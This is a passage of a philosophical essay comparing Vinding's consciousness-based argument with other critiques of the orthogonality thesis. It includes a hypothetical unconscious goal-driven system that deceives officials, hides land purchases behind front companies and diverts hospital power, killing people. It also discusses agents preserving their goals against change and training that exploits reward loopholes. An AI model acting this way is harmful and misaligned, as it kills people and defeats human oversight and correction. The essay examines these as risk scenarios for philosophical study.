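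Dung then grants strong internalism and argues that it still wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but have no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say he isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. Similarly, if a superintelligence stated that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that the statement wasn't a sincere moral judgment, not that the killing was impossible. Dung's point also applies to Pearce, whose claim about agony settles only whether to say that an indifferent agent "understands" it.

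Dung says that a successful attack on the orthogonality thesis would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. Vinding's material suggests one such argument. If nothing counts as suffering unless the sufferer wants it to stop, then any being that has suffered has had the goal of ending its own suffering. And if wisdom about ethics requires having suffered, every wise being must have had that goal at some point. I think this is the best case for a link between consciousness and goals, but it establishes little. The goal concerns only the being's own suffering, which the sadist also wants to avoid. And if false memories of pain are enough for knowing what pain is like, a being could have that knowledge without ever having had the goal.

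### Bostrom's and Armstrong's replies

Bostrom's main reply is that an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty for understanding moral facts. If that faculty is consciousness, Vinding can respond that such an agent would not be a superintelligence as Bostrom defined it in 1998. The response is fair, but the orthogonality thesis covers "more or less any level of intelligence" in the instrumental sense, and an agent can have a high level of that intelligence without meeting the 1998 definition.

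Bostrom also has a reply that works even if the agent is conscious and understands morality perfectly. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent could still pursue any course of action if it had other desires strong enough to override them. A sand-counting superintelligence might want to help people but keep counting sand, much as a person might believe she should give away most of her income but not do it.

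His discussion of why agents protect their goals suggests a further difficulty. An agent will usually do more for its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. Suppose an unconscious sand-counter predicted that acquiring experiences would make it care about suffering. It would then count less sand, which is a bad outcome by its present goal, so it would have a reason to remain unconscious. This would hold even if remaining unconscious kept it from qualifying as a superintelligence, since qualifying is not one of its goals.

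Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues more directly that highly capable agents can exist with almost any goal. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is extremely good at maximizing whatever reward signal someone gives it. No computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine a similar agent designing a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If the imagined agent would succeed, then the smaller machine is possible.

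Anyone who denies this for some goal must make surprisingly strong claims. One is that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal. Another is that a human society could not itself pursue the goal effectively, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. The point about societies is especially relevant to the reconstruction because their members are conscious and know what suffering is like. Armstrong notes that many people used to enjoy torture and executions as public entertainment.

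Another of his arguments uses an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a less capable AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. A defender of the reconstruction could reasonably answer that if every superintelligence is conscious and cares about suffering, the oracle might lie or refuse to help with a harmful plan. But an oracle that could answer questions about chemistry, logistics and public opinion would be enough, even if it was not wise about ethics. Vinding's argument gives no reason to think that such an oracle would have to be conscious.

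Armstrong deliberately sets aside the debate over moral realism, so he does not refute the reconstruction's moral premises. He puts the burden of proof on people who think enough ability would produce morality, and repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

### An unconscious system with a harmful goal

Suppose an unconscious system has one final goal, to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, and is better than any human at engineering, strategy and persuasion. It designs faster chips and cheaper power stations. It plans years ahead, buys land through companies that appear unrelated, and works out which officials could stop it. It finds the argument most likely to convince each minister in a government and persuades them to divert electricity from towns and hospitals, which kills many people.

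If Vinding is right, this system knows nothing of what the patients experienced and would have no idea whether extreme suffering has moral priority. It therefore lacks general wisdom and is not a superintelligence in the 1998 sense. But the plan didn't require it to settle that moral question. The system had to predict that patients would die without power and that their families would protest, and it could learn both from records of earlier blackouts.

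Persuasion is the skill that Vinding's supporters could most plausibly say requires experience. Pearce argues that a system with no insight into minds would have to predict people by calculating the physics of their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. He also argues that humans could outwit such a system. But he concedes that his argument "isn't decisive" and that statistics and simple regularities already predict a lot of human behavior. The research on moral advice makes his argument harder to accept. Raters found GPT-4's answers about as useful as a professional ethicist's, so if GPT-4 is unconscious, a system can learn what people find convincing without experiencing anything.

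It is less clear whether anyone could build a system with such broad skills and such a simple goal. Dung points out that engineers already train systems to maximize almost any reward they specify, including ones that make little sense. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. He leaves open whether the same method could produce the ability to solve many kinds of real-world problems, whatever the reward.

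Vinding doubts that the plan would succeed. In his reply to Gloor, he argues that no single system is likely to become so much more capable than everyone else, and that people would use their own specialized software to detect and stop it. These objections are serious, but they don't depend on whether the system is conscious, since they would apply equally to one that felt everything its victims felt.

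If we give the system experiences, including pain, it might become a superintelligence by Vinding's standard. Whether it would return the electricity depends on the disputed premises about moral truth and motivation. It might care, or it might be as indifferent as the woman unmoved by a stranger's pain. If we leave the system unconscious but change its goal to preventing pain, it could supply the hospitals with better anesthetics and more reliable power. Pearce allows for this too, since he says an unconscious system could either help or harm sentient beings.

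## How the essay differs from other critiques of the orthogonality thesis

Vinding's chapter has played almost no part in the wider debate about the orthogonality thesis, and discussion of it seems to have been confined to comments on online forums. The closest discussion elsewhere is a 2017 conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, to which Vinding replied, but it was about his views on intelligence and tools, not consciousness. Critics of the thesis, or of how others use it, mostly ask what a very intelligent agent would think about its own goals.

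### Two meanings of "intelligence" in the case for existential risk

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), object to a popular argument that relies on the thesis. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
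3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine a mind like ours with more of every ability. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

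Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a mind that far exceeds ours should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the system would be dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a system that can do this should also be able to ask whether winning matters. If it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, they see no reason why it couldn't also think that some things are more important than the game.

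Like Müller and Cannon, Vinding takes the breadth of Bostrom's definition seriously. They infer that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, and he infers that it would have experiences. Vinding's complaint about the word "intelligence" differs more from theirs. He objects to equating cognitive abilities with the power to achieve goals. He compares IQ to a country's GDP, a useful number that depends on countless different things, and notes that nobody expects GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level. This is a reason to doubt the first premise, which Müller and Cannon accept.

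Müller and Cannon's argument does not involve consciousness, but Vinding's view of it would affect one of their examples. They complain that defenders of the risk argument draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts a game-playing AI could have and the thoughts it could not. One thought it supposedly could not have is that stabbing a human hurts and should therefore be avoided. If Vinding is right, an unconscious AI could not fully understand this thought, though it could understand robbing a bank. The line would then not be wholly arbitrary, and his premise would support the defenders' position.

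In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that all intelligence is instrumental. An AI that wants only to make paperclips could judge a switch to preserving ecosystems only by the number of paperclips that would result, so it would almost always keep its goal, much as Bostrom had argued. In Häggström's exception, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

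Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Likewise, if a Go-playing AI takes "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins at Go", it could consider whether killing everyone is bad in itself and correctly conclude that it isn't. Häggström admits that this assumes value words refer to the agent's own goals, which moral realists deny.

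Dung gives an answer that doesn't depend on this assumption. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could therefore reason about morality better than anyone and, like Dung's amoral professor, have no inclination to act on its conclusions. Dung accepts that humans often revise their goals, but he suggests that an AI's final goal might resemble our drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. The comparison isn't perfect, because hunger strikers act against their drive for food. But they do so for something else they care about, and an AI with a single final goal would have no other final goal to weigh against it.

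Dung's answer seems right as a defense of the thesis. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence could question its goal, but not that it would want to, or that it would choose a safer one. They conclude that the standard argument for risk fails, but that a highly capable instrumental AI could still do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better in a few strategically important areas. Such an AI would not need the general wisdom that Vinding discusses.

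*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing intelligence, the efficient pursuit of a given goal, from wisdom, which involves questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing. On this account, great intelligence without wisdom is possible, and the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. Vinding can agree that such a system is possible, but he would not call it a superintelligence, because Bostrom's 1998 definition includes general wisdom.

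### Whether a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog challenges the thesis more directly in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He argues that if moral realism is true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and a fully rational agent would act on it. An AI able to take over the world would presumably know calculus and logic, so he sees no reason to expect it to fail only at morality. He thinks moral realism is about 85 percent likely to be true and puts the orthogonality thesis near 50 percent.

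Unlike Müller and Cannon, he discusses whether the AI would need to be conscious. He considers the objection that an unconscious AI would not know what pleasure is like and so would not realize that it matters, and gives three replies:

- An AI smart enough to destroy the world might have to be conscious.
- A vastly intelligent AI might work out that some experiences are desirable without having any.
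- It might try to become conscious, much as we might try a new experience if many aliens told us it was supremely good.

The first reply resembles the consciousness claim, but it is about dangerous systems rather than systems that meet a definition. Vinding's argument doesn't support it. Vinding would reject the second reply. The third assumes that the AI already wants whatever is good, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

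Vinding's view of phenomenal knowledge therefore weakens this critique if the AI is unconscious. A commenter sympathetic to moral realism similarly worried that an AI unable to feel pleasure or suffering would never have access to the moral facts. Someone who shared this worry and Vinding's doubts about digital sentience would expect even very capable computers to remain ignorant of why suffering matters.

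The most common objection in the comments is that an AI could know the moral truth and not care. One commenter pointed out that moral realism is the claim that there are moral facts, and that it takes a further premise to conclude that these facts motivate whoever knows them. Bentham's Bulldog agreed and defended the premise with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the man would change if he were fully rational. But the man already knows all the relevant facts, including that Tuesday is only a label. Calling his preference irrational doesn't give us a reason to think that more intelligence would remove it.

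Another commenter compared morality to geometry. Mathematicians found consistent geometries without Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which had seemed too obvious to question for centuries. An alien mind might similarly start from different moral assumptions and reason well from them. Bentham's Bulldog replied that nobody has to be stupid to reject the orthogonality thesis, which does not address the comparison. The comparison does not refute moral realism, but it shows that good reasoning alone might not lead every mind to the same morality.

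A third objection, about engineering, came from a commenter who wrote a line of code that ranks possible futures by how many paperclips they contain. The commenter pointed out that a programmer would have to add something to make the machine consider suffering. Bentham's Bulldog granted that someone could write a program that predicts the effects of actions and chooses among them, but he doubted that the training needed to make a system generally intelligent would leave it with a goal like maximizing paperclips. By this point they were disagreeing about which agents engineers are likely to build, rather than which agents are possible, the subject of Bostrom's thesis.

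Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think his argument makes AI safe, and he gives AI about an 8 percent chance of ending humanity. He thinks that someone who was 99 percent sure of disaster and found his philosophical views plausible should lower their estimate to about 50 percent. He also says that if the AI discovered that killing us was objectively good, we ought not to object.

Häggström takes this possibility seriously. He uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined view that there are moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever learns them must act on them. If all this is true and the correct morality is to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. So even an AI that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might be a disaster for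 humanity. Bostrom once suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

Two more recent texts make similar arguments from moral realism. One of them, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, which LessWrong users were discussing by September 2025, claims only that superintelligent agents are "very likely to be moral". It argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs constrain goals. Vinding's chapter gives a reason to doubt that an unconscious system would form true moral beliefs, however many other truths it knew.

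*Against Coercion* (2026) adds the condition that the AI is a genuine moral agent. Such an AI would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But *Against Coercion* also says that moral agents can break moral laws, which is why we praise and blame them. If so, a genuine moral agent might know the objective values and still violate them.

### Personal identity and concern for others

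*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong post by a writer whom commenters address as Jonatas, tries to get from knowing that one's own pain is bad to caring about a stranger's. His first premise is close to Vinding's moral realism. He says that we feel good experiences as good and bad ones as bad, and that we are more certain of this than of anything in the outside world, which could be a simulation. He concludes that only such experiences have value in themselves.

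Jonatas's second premise is that personal identity is an illusion. On this view, the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow is related to you in the same way as any other organism, so you have no reason to favor that person over a stranger. He thinks a superintelligence would find both premises obvious and would therefore take every sentient being into account.

Consciousness is essential to Jonatas's argument, which treats it as the source of all value. Jonatas concedes in the comments that engineers could make machines that are unconscious or have no good or bad feelings. Such a machine would have to infer from living things that these feelings exist, or perhaps deduce it from scratch. Otherwise, it might conclude that there are no moral facts. Vinding's chapter would help Jonatas answer this problem, because Vinding holds that an unconscious machine would not be a superintelligence.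 His claim about consciousness would do less to support the critiques by Müller and Cannon and by Bentham's Bulldog.

But even if the claim were true, the argument from personal identity would still fail. One commenter replied that even if logic gives us no reason to favor ourselves, it gives us no reason not to, and evolved creatures do favor themselves. A machine could likewise have a goal about whatever is causally continuous with itself. That goal doesn't depend on there being a deeper self, so learning that personal identity is an illusion wouldn't show that the goal was a mistake.

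Jonatas also said that the ethically good is, by definition, what one rationally ought to do. A commenter answered that making an AI "rational" in this sense would be exactly as hard as making it friendly. This reply seems decisive, since defining good behavior as rational doesn't show which AIs will behave well. Jonatas accepts that humans could force an AI to produce unethical results, and he considers this the most serious existential risk.

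In *You Are Them* (2017), Vinding argues that the ordinary view of persons as separate selves is mistaken and that this matters greatly for ethics. He doesn't use this idea in "Consciousness – Orthogonal or Crucial?". Jonatas refers to Parfit, Pearce and the philosopher Daniel Kolak, but not to Vinding, and nothing in the post suggests that either writer influenced the other. Vinding also doesn't say in the chapter what his argument implies about the dangers of AI. In a separate essay comparing chimps, humans and AI, he says his points are "by no means a case for complacency about risks from AI".

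| Author | Claim denied | Role of consciousness | Implication for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinding | A superintelligence could be unconscious | It is what the argument tries to establish | None stated in the chapter |
| Müller and Cannon | The standard argument for existential risk is sound | None | Capable AI could still do great damage |
| Bentham's Bulldog | The orthogonality thesis is obviously true | An AI may need it to learn that pleasure matters | About an 8 percent chance that AI ends humanity |
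| Jonatas | A superintelligence could have any values | It is the source of all value | The main danger is human error |

### Language models and selection pressure

Critics have also used language models to make a different kind of argument, based on how engineers actually build AI. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of AI behavior based on science fiction, reports data that "appears to be challenging" the thesis. It suggests that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, so an AI that turns everyone into paperclips is unlikely.

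Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model avoids this problem by choosing words that would plausibly come next in human writing, which contains human values. On this account, a model asked to maximize paperclip production would not suggest using human flesh.

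Heylighen and Vinding disagree about what an unconscious system can learn. Heylighen thinks language models feel nothing, because they have no vulnerable body to keep alive, but still absorb enough ethics to give good answers. Vinding thinks an unconscious entity would be clueless about the deepest ethical questions. Both could be partly right. A model can learn from text that using people as raw material is wrong, because nearly everyone who writes about it condemns it. But text alone doesn't settle whether extreme suffering overrides everything else, because people disagree about that.

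Heylighen also argues that an AI with one overriding goal could not act intelligently in the real world, because it would have to examine an impossible number of plans. This argument is weak. By his own estimate, chess has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences of moves, yet programs whose only goal is to win play it better than any human. They use good shortcuts to find promising moves, without needing more goals. Developers also don't train language models only on human writing, since, as Dung notes, they put commercial models through reinforcement learning afterwards. Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximize one measure leads systems to exploit loopholes.

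*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* is more cautious about final goals. It accepts that Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" strongly supports the idea that a superintelligence could have an amoral final goal, but finds that support weak when it comes to how the agent pursues the goal.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, argues that competition would favor some goals over others. Agents that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world would tend to outlast agents that don't. Häggström had suggested that the truth might lie between two extremes, that an agent could settle on almost any goal and that every agent ends up with the same moral goal. The post responds that if all agents do tend toward one goal, it is "neither human morality nor paperclips" but the improvement of intelligence itself.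 This argument doesn't depend on moral truths or consciousness, and the post says the argument doesn't guarantee that such agents would be compatible with humans.
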